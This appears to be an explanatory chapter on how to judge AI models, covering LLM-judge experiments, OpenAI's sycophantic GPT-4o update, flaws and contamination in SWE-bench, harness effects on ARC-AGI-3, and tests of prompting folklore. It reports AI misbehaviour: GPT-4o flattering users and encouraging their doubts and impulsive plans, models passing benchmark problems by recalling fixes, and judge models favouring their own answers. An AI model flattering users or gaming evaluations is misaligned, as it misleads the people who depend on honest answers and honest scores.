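Correctness had little to do with this result, because the judges were mostly choosing between two working programs with different explanations. When the researchers counted every problem that both models solved as a draw, 94% of the beginner's comparisons on the original prompts were draws, as were 86% on the personalised ones. On inspection, GPT-5.1 tended to answer a bare request with a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutorial-style answers. Judges using the beginner's criteria therefore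 marked GPT-5.1 down for leaving out unrequested explanations, though it supplied explanations on request.

Which figure applies to a real beginner depends on what she types. Many students paste in an exercise word for word, and for them 0.03 may be a better estimate than 0.77. When the researchers added just one to three words, such as asking for a "simple" function, GPT-5.1's share rose only to 0.16. Most of the reversal came from detailed instructions of the kind an experienced user of language models would write.

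### GPT-5.1 as contestant, prompt writer and judge

GPT-5.1 competed in this contest, rewrote the prompts and was one of three judges. The other judges were GPT-OSS-20B, which also competed, and Qwen3-14B, a model from another company. A model might favour answers that resemble its own, or write prompts that happen to suit it, and either would distort the result.

Itzhak and colleagues checked for self-preference among the judges by discarding the votes of the two models being compared, which left only Qwen3-14B. For the beginner, GPT-5.1's share of wins still rose from 7% on the original prompts to 72% on the personalised ones, so self-preference doesn't explain the reversal. The advanced developer's result was less stable. On personalised prompts, GPT-5.1 won 58% of the comparisons with all three judges but 40% with Qwen3-14B alone.

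In another check, Qwen3-32B rewrote the prompts, and GPT-5.1 was no longer a judge. GPT-5.1's share for the beginner then rose from 0.04 to only 0.40, so it still lost to the smaller model. The paper suggests this was probably because GPT-5.1 was no longer judging, since it had rated its own answers more favourably for this profile.

Judging by the other figures, this can't be the whole reason. If the three judges voted equally often in the main experiment, the shares of their votes that went to GPT-5.1 must add up to 3 × 0.77, or 2.31. Qwen3-14B's share was 0.72, which leaves 1.59 for the other two. GPT-5.1's own share can't be more than 1, so GPT-OSS-20B's must be at least 0.59. Without GPT-5.1's votes, the average would still have been at least about 0.65. The rest of the fall to 0.40 probably came from the new prompts. The size of the effect, and even which model wins, seem to depend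 on who writes as the beginner.

The rewriting could also change the task. For the advanced developer, Qwen3-32B turned the one-line problem about bits into a request for code that would run on an embedded device with one megabyte of memory, with speed measurements and protection against conflicts between parallel threads. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 87% of problems in both the original and the personalised form, which suggests that most rewrites left the task intact. However, code written for a rewrite with added demands can still pass the benchmark's tests.

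Across the whole experiment, pairs of language-model judges agreed on 78% of comparisons. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39. For comparison, the researchers asked six graduate students to judge answers without knowing which model had written them. On original prompts, the students agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the language-model judges 89% of the time. Agreement on typical pairs is probably lower, because the researchers had left out pairs on which the language-model judges disagreed too much.

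On personalised prompts, the students agreed with each other only 40% of the time and with the language models 50% of the time, no better than chance. There were only eight such items, and students said they skimmed the longest answers. Itzhak and colleagues call this result inconclusive and say they can't rule out a bias shared by the language models. The students also never compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, so no human judgement supports the move from 0.03 to 0.77. The experiment gives good evidence that prompts and criteria can change which model a panel of language models prefers, but it doesn't show which model beginners would prefer.

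### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

In April 2025, impressions of GPT-4o conflicted with measurements of it, and the disagreement affected hundreds of millions of people. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it every few months. On 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

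OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company produced the update. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

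Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds that this version had stood out among several candidates and that users given it were more likely to come back each day.

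OpenAI's experts also spent time talking to the model, in what the company called "vibe checks", and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody doing this testing explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found the model off, and three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

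A complaint about sycophancy is more useful to a manager than a feeling that something is off, because it is a prediction that someone can test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers had favourable numbers and a few people's doubts, and they released the model because the users who had tried it liked it.

Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained that the model called people brilliant and visionary, and quoted it as telling someone "You are divine and chosen". People picked these examples because they were absurd, but the café question was a better test than most because the person asking knew what an honest answer would be.

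By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. That night it edited the system prompt, which reduced the flattery without changing the model's weights, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Accounts differ on which version came back. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as one from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report it was one from late March 2025 and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates made the model too flattering.

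OpenAI acknowledged that the pattern was real, but its cause is less certain. The company's short first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, and the May post gave a combination of changes as an "early assessment". Neither post reports an experiment that removed the new reward and left the other changes in place. If the March version was already sycophantic, a reward introduced in April can't be the only cause. Users who saw the flattery had no way of knowing about the reward.

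Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published model specification has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had stated the goal but hadn't checked before release whether the model met it. In May it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and would block a release if testers' impressions were bad, even when an A/B test looked good.

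### When an impression should override a metric

OpenAI gave users' ratings more weight than its testers' doubts, but those ratings were also impressions. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, often just after reading it. Collecting thousands of ratings reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias most users share, and many people like being praised. OpenAI's testers were fewer, but they had long conversations with the model and knew how it was supposed to behave under the specification.

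The A/B test also reused a signal from training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up, then counted thumbs-up ratings among the signs that the update was good. A model that had learned to flatter would score well on that measure because it flattered users. An impression deserves the most weight when, as here, the metric doesn't measure the suspected problem or would improve because of it. It deserves much less when a direct test is available. If a programmer feels that a model's code is unreliable but it passes thorough tests on her own project, she should mostly believe the tests.

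OpenAI's testers became famous for the one occasion when they were right, which is the strongest reason for caution about their judgment. To tell how reliable their objections are, we would also need to know how often they objected to updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI hasn't published those rates, but as an invented example, suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. In a hundred updates, they would object to 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so only 23% of their objections would be right. Stopping every update they objected to would still make sense if a serious fault did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a needless delay (27/8), which may well be true for a product with 500 million weekly users.

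Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, accepts that experts may notice subtle changes that benchmarks and crowds of raters miss. She doubts that their judgements are stable or that they show how risky an update is. People's ideas of what is appropriate for a model differ, and they change as people learn what it can do. She also notes that a dangerous change of tone is easier to recognise in hindsight than to predict.

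Ordinary users' impressions have further weaknesses. Users generally know which model they are using, so its reputation and price can influence how they judge its answers. They also tend to post only the striking answers. Since many make up their prompts as they go, they often can't repeat the test that convinced them.

When testers complain about a new model, the company can measure the problem before deciding how to respond. For sycophancy, it could give the old and new models 40 bad business ideas, each presented as the user's own. Readers who don't know which model wrote which answer would count how many ideas each model endorsed. If the old model endorsed 5 and the new one 20, the difference would be 37.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 9.5, far too large to attribute to chance. The work might take a few days.

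In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler says the missing test was only part of the problem, and asks what it would have shown if OpenAI had run it. A test using forty business ideas would not show whether the model encourages someone's delusions over a month of conversation. A new test covers the complaint that prompted it, so the company still needs people to use the model and notice problems that nobody thought to test for.

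A user choosing between two models can make her impressions more reliable with a blind test. She can take twenty requests from last month's work, write down what she wants from the answers, give the requests to both models, and have a colleague remove the models' names and shuffle the order of the answers. If she prefers the new model's answer in fifteen or more of the twenty, she probably has a real preference, because someone choosing at random would pick it that often only about 2% of the time.

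## What a benchmark score predicts: SWE-bench Verified

Most people compare models by looking up a benchmark score rather than running a blind test of their own. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Developers widely quoted the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified from its release in August 2024 until early 2026. A model that scores 80% has passed 400 of its 500 problems, and developers may naturally expect it to fix four in five of the bugs in their own software.

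### How a model earns a point

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. A project's users report bugs or ask for features in posts called issues. A programmer may answer an issue with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the main code.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this public record into a benchmark for language models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result. They then ran the new tests before and after each programmer's fix, and kept the 2,294 problems where at least one test went from failing to passing.

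The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. In one problem, from the web toolkit Django, the login code looked up a user in the database even when no username was given. The programmer fixed this with two lines that made the function stop early if the username or password was missing.

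A program scores the model's patch without anyone reading the code. It applies the patch and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check that the issue is fixed, and others check that the rest of the project still works. The model gets the point if every test passes and nothing otherwise.

### From 2% to 81%

Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the problems in the first results, and Claude 3 Opus later solved 3.79%. These scores are now out of date, and they were partly due to the set-up. The models couldn't search the code themselves. A retrieval program chose which files to show them, and in one configuration it missed every relevant file almost half the time. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

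OpenAI found that some problems in the original SWE-bench were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. A score on Verified can't be compared with one on the original set, because the engineers removed many problems that a good programmer would have failed.

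The best models solved 40% to 52% of Verified in early 2025, according to *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The rise from 2% to 81% came from better models, better harnesses and a cleaner set of problems.

### Tests that reject correct code

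Slow progress near the top made OpenAI suspect that the remaining problems were faulty. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

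In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features outside the issue's description. The fix for one mathematics library had resolved three issues, but the benchmark described only one of them and tested all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

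These percentages correspond to 49, 26 and 7 problems, or 82 in total, which is 16.4% of the 500. If the faulty tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. But a correct solution may still pass if it happens to use the expected name or cover the unmentioned features, so a perfect programmer would score between 83.6% and 100%, provided the other 418 problems are sound. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest. o3 passed those consistently, so their tests evidently accept some solutions, but they might accept bad ones too.

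A score well above 84% means that a model has passed some of the faulty problems. It may have been lucky or thorough, or it may have seen the original fix in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

A lower score can also include such passes. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems, a score of 80%, but 31 of those are faulty problems it passed because it remembered the fix. It solved the other 369, which is 88% of the 418 problems not known to be faulty. A second model that solved the same 369 but remembered no fixes would score 74%. That difference of about 6 points is as large as the top score's entire improvement in the six months before the audit.

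### Problems the models had seen

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when a model's training data includes the benchmark's problems or answers. SWE-bench is especially at risk because its issues and fixes come from public projects, and model developers commonly train on those projects' code.

To look for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem's description, human fix and tests, and let it spend 15 turns trying different prompts on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three tested models reproduced parts of some problems or fixes.

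The published examples vary in strength. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition in the Django login fix, but the question had quoted most of the issue's title, which makes half of that condition obvious. The other half, about the password, is harder to explain. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word, but the comment was already in the project's code before the fix, so the model could have learned it there. The clearest case is Gemini 3 Flash, which was given only the problem's ID and reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

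Evidence that a model remembers a problem doesn't show how much memory raised its score. The model might have solved the login problem anyway. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but gives no figure for the effect. In one of the near-impossible problems, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added it around version 4.1. That is an unfair advantage on the test, but knowing a library's history is also useful in ordinary programming work.

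Someone without access to the training data can look for contamination by comparing a model's results on old and new problems. Jimenez and colleagues tried this in 2023 and found that Claude 2 solved 4.87% of problems from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones. They took the small difference as a good sign, but with so few successes, a moderate advantage from memory would have been hard to detect. All those problems are now old enough for newer models to have trained on them. Testing those models this way requires fresh problems that are about as hard as the old ones.

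### The replacement had the same trouble

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, five to a task, and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the 731. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

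These figures imply that the leading model had passed many broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. Even if it passed all 531 tasks that the agents and the researcher considered sound, the other 56 passes must have come from broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks.

A model can also pass a broken task without remembering the answer if the tests check too little and accept an incomplete fix. In the audit of Pro, the engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark. Such lenient tests raise the score of a poor model, while overly strict tests lower the score of a good one. These errors may roughly cancel in the total, but that doesn't make the total a reliable guide to how many tasks a model did properly.

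### Would the maintainers accept it?

Maintainers may not want code even if it passes the tests. METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The pull requests covered 95 problems and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told which changes were written by people and which by AI.

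Reviewers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than they had on the benchmark, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Maintainers rejected some patches only because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue, although they had passed the tests.

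The adjustment depends on 47 human patches, and METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty from that sample. Maintainers accepted 32 of the 47, which gives a 95% interval of about 54% to 82% for the baseline. METR's averages imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time and that maintainers accepted about 23% of their attempts. Across that interval, the gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted acceptance rate ranges from about 16 to 30 points, so the gap is very likely real but its size is uncertain. The evidence is much weaker for METR's other finding, that acceptance by maintainers is improving more slowly than benchmark scores. When METR counted only models that had led the field at their release, the difference in trend could easily have been due to chance.

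In one of METR's checks, the maintainers also reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, in which engineers examined problems that a strong model kept failing and considered whether the tests could reject correct code. METR hadn't chosen its patches at random, and many of them may simply have been wrong. With only 27 problems, METR's result is also compatible with the tests rejecting valid patches for up to about 19% of such problems.

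The review differed from normal work in ways that could have helped or hurt the models. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would usually demand, but each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise a change until the maintainers are satisfied. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and thinks better prompts would solve many of the problems.

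The benchmark score may be a fair guide to how often a user who will read and correct the code gets a useful start, but it is a poor guide to how often she can merge the first draft. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems in METR's sample and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality. Differences like this may be one reason many users report that a model feels better or worse than its score.

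### One model, two scores

A developer's harness can change a score as much as a new model can. An example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people needed, so it isn't just the share of games solved.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and in July 2026 the company looked into why. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some short notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised long records instead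 of losing the oldest part. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested it both ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own system for preserving reasoning and summarising. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

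| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. In the Standard harness, it also did better with no effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the Standard harness keeps, but ARC Prize didn't test this.

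Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The technology news site TNW had published this comparison itself, but its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, 55 points more than Sol. Changing the harness at the same effort added another 36 points. Astra was a large advance, but comparing the two scores directly attributes both gains to the model.

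ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter better estimates what a customer will get from a product that uses the developer's own settings. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retain reasoning and summarise long records. Someone who uses the same model through another company's software may get neither feature.

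Harnesses affect coding scores too. METR took its patches from runs by the research group Epoch AI, whose scores tended to be lower than those the developers reported, plausibly because its harness was less tuned to the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, validated its own set-up for SWE-bench Pro by reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Without such a check, a difference of a few points between scores from different harnesses is weak evidence about the models.

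### Predicting success on a single task

Even an accurate score is an average, but a user usually wants to know about one task. If a model gets 80% on a benchmark, the score alone implies an 80% chance of solving each problem, from the easiest to the hardest. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success on individual tasks by rating what each task demands and comparing that with what the model can do.

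The 18 scales describe levels of demand from 0, meaning none, to 5 and above. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how much work it involves, since getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved without her knowing might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic. A nineteenth number records how hard it is to guess the answer, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

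GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, after its ratings on a sample had agreed well with those of five people. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher, and fitted a curve to its success at each level. In a simple form, the curve is

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(s(d − a)))

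where d is the level of demand, s is how steeply success falls and a is the ability. When d equals a, the chance is 50%. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If s were 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration, it would have an 88% chance at level 3 and a 26% chance at level 5.

A model's average score drops when someone adds harder questions, but its ability should stay roughly the same. Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands can also suggest why the model would fail. If its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the task demands more than its ability on the second scale.

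For the actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model, which used the 19 numbers to estimate the chance of a right answer. They compared it with a predictor based on the words in the question and with a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. The table shows how well each predictor separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUC, the same ranking measure as Vafa and colleagues:

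| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The average score would get 0.5, the same as a coin toss, because it can't rank one question above another. The demand ratings have no advantage over the fine-tuned Llama on familiar tasks, but they become useful when the questions are of a new kind, as they are for most users. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by only about 4 percentage points on average.

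The predictions were worse for the models most like today's. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1, which reasons at length before it answers. The researchers suspect there were too few very difficult questions to show where the stronger models fail. All 15 models are now old, and newer ones would need even harder questions.

The method also predicts whether a benchmark will mark an answer as correct, so any marking errors affect its predictions. It requires a model's results on many rated questions to predict the result on a new one, although a smaller selection of questions gave nearly the same ability estimates. The questions are in text, and few require a model to act and adapt to the results, as repairing a large program does.

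A programmer can get a more direct estimate for her own project. She could take thirty issues her team has already resolved in private code, restore the code to its state before each fix, and give each issue to the model in the tool she intends to use. Then she can count the patches she would merge. If she would merge 15 of the 30, the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 68%. This is much less precise than a score from 500 problems, but it uses her code, her tool and her standard for what is acceptable.

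## Beliefs about prompts put to the test: tips, threats and politeness

Many users follow rules for wording their requests to a language model. Four especially popular ones are to offer the model a tip, threaten it, be polite to it, and tell it that it is an expert. Researchers have tested whether several of these rules improve the model's answers.

### Where the rules came from

The advice to offer a model a tip spread in late 2023, when some users were also claiming that a December date in the prompt made answers shorter. According to eDiscovery Today's *GPT-4 is Getting Lazier* (2023), a programmer asked ChatGPT for some code and added that she wouldn't tip, would tip $20, or would tip $200 for a perfect solution. She repeated this five times. Answers were 11% longer than average with the $200 offer, 6% longer with $20 and 2% shorter with no tip. Windows Central reported these results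 under the headline *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*, but the test measured only the length of answers to one request, not their accuracy.

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in a podcast interview that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them" (quoted in Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you*). *Principled Instructions Are All You Need for Questioning LLaMA-1/2, GPT-3.5/4* (2023), an early collection of prompting advice, recommended offering a tip and writing "You will be penalized". It also advised people who want concise answers to leave out "please" and "thank you".

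*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) gave academic support to the use of emotional appeals. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a method they called EmotionPrompt, adding eleven emotional sentences, such as "This is very important to my career", to prompts for six models. They reported relative improvements of 8% on the fairly easy Instruction Induction tasks and 115% on harder tasks from BIG-Bench.

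Both percentages match the results for the best of the eleven sentences. In the basic test on the easy tasks, the models averaged 51.65% with the original prompts, 51.98% across all eleven sentences and 55.24% with the best one. Across the four versions of this test, the best sentence's relative gains were 7.0%, 7.4%, 9.2% and 8.4%, an average of 8.0%. Using the average of all eleven sentences instead gives a gain of 2.2%.

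Picking the best sentence after seeing the scores produces a gain even if none of the sentences works. Suppose all eleven are useless and chance moves each one's score by a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the eleven would then score about 3.2 points too high on average, compared with the 3.6 points that the best sentence gained in the basic test.

The 115% is the average of a 17% gain with ordinary prompts and a 213% gain with prompts that another program wrote. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a human expert's performance, the best emotional sentence raised the score of the program's prompts from 2.4 to 7.5, which is still below the 10.2 that the ordinary prompts scored without an emotional sentence.

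### A hundred answers to every question

The Generative AI Labs at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, publish a series of reports on prompting. The first, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field answer about 65% of the questions correctly.

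The researchers asked each question 100 times with each of four prompts, collecting 19,800 answers per prompt from each model. One prompt used the benchmark's usual wording, including an instruction on how to format the answer, and another left this instruction out. The other two began "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

Meincke and colleagues asked the model each question 100 times and set three thresholds for passing it: all 100 answers right, at least 90, and at least 51. The strictest threshold suits work that can't tolerate any errors, and the loosest suits a user who asks several times and takes the majority answer. With the usual prompt, GPT-4o passed about 30% of the questions at the strictest threshold, 36% at the middle one and 47% at the loosest.

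The report compares these figures with a guessing rate of 25% and concludes that GPT-4o was not significantly better than guessing at the strictest threshold. That comparison is too harsh, because the 25% applies to someone who guesses once and then repeats the same answer. Someone who guessed afresh each time would have almost no chance of getting even 51 answers out of 100 right.

Leaving out the formatting instruction lowered GPT-4o's pass rate by 8.6 points at the strictest threshold but by only 1.5 at the loosest, a drop small enough that it could easily be chance. The instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent without much changing how often most of them were right.

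Politeness made little difference overall. The table shows how many percentage points more questions each model passed with "I order you" than with "Please":

| Right answers needed | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| 90 of 100 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| 51 of 100 | +4.0 | −6.6 |

Only the 6.6-point difference was statistically significant. It favoured "Please", while GPT-4o's results leaned the other way. The margins of error are mostly about 4 points either way, so a small average effect is still possible. The researchers also usually told the model that it was "a very intelligent assistant", which is much like giving it an expert role. They found no evidence that removing this noticeably changed average performance.

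On some questions, though, the two phrases gave very different results. The share of right answers differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 answers per phrase, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so chance probably doesn't explain these gaps, even though they were the largest among 198 questions. This assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful because the researchers set the temperature to 0.

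### Why the average barely moves

Meincke and colleagues list the ten questions with the largest differences in each direction. These differences add up to 315 points one way and 399 the other, a net difference of 84 points. That changes the average across all 198 questions by only 0.4 points.

In a simpler example, a model answers each of twenty questions correctly half the time. Adding a phrase raises its accuracy to 80% on ten of them and lowers it to 20% on the other ten. The new average is (10 × 80 + 10 × 20)/20, or 50%, the same as before.

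People often try a phrase like this because they have just had a wrong answer. In the example, the next answer has an 80% chance of being right on ten of the questions and a 20% chance on the others, so half of these users will get a right answer with the phrase. Half would also have got one by asking again without it, but they didn't try that, so the users who got a right answer can now recommend the phrase as something that worked for them.

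A more careful user could still be misled. If she asks one question 100 times with the phrase and 100 times without it, she will see the phrase raise the success rate from about 50% to about 80%, or lower it to about 20%. She will be right about her question, but she can't tell from this whether the phrase will help with the next one. Half of the users who test this carefully will recommend the phrase, and half will warn against it.

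Testing more questions helps much more than repeating one. The standard error of the estimated average effect is

√((s² + v/n)/Q)

where Q is the number of questions, n is the number of times the user asks each one with and without the phrase, s is how much the true effect varies between questions, and v is the variance of the difference between two single answers. In the example s is 0.3 and v is 0.41. Asking one question 100 times each way gives a standard error of 31 percentage points. Asking 100 questions once each way takes the same number of answers and gives a standard error of 7.

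Politeness may not have caused the large swings in the Wharton data. The researchers compared one polite sentence with one command, and when a model is nearly split between two answers, almost any change in wording might change which one it gives. Testing several of each would show whether the polite sentences help on the same questions.

Some of the variation between questions seems predictable. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences expressing emotions such as fear or happiness before questions from six benchmarks, and found mostly small average changes. They then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. Unlike Li and colleagues, they tested its choices on questions set aside for testing. The gains were modest but more reliable than those from using one emotion throughout. Ordinary users have no such program, so they can't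 tell which questions a phrase will help.

### The case for rudeness

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found that GPT-4o answered more accurately when prompts were rude. They had ChatGPT write fifty multiple-choice questions, added phrases in five tones, and ran each version ten times. Accuracy rose from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones, which used phrases such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

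On fifty questions, a difference of 4 points is two questions. The researchers' statistical test compared the ten runs, so it shows that the difference was repeatable on these fifty questions but not that it would appear on others. The Wharton study had about four times as many questions and ten times as many runs of each, though it tested only a mild command and no insults.

Dobariya and Kumar repeated their test in a second *Mind Your Tone* paper in February 2026, and the advantage of rude prompts almost disappeared. GPT-4o scored 82.2% on the same fifty questions with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. On 570 questions from the MMLU benchmark, it scored 81.0% and 81.2%.

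The same paper reported larger effects from threats, including an 11-point drop for GPT-5-nano. Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions again. This time they used new phrases and told the models to reason step by step. The table shows how many points accuracy changed when a threat replaced the neutral prompt:

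| Model | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

Three of the four effects changed direction. In May, the researchers suggested that GPT-5-nano treats hostile prompts as possible attempts to get around its safety rules, and checks for violations at the expense of working on the question. They called such explanations speculative, and the drop they were explaining didn't recur in July. The new phrases or the step-by-step reasoning might account for that, but both changed at once, so the results can't show which.

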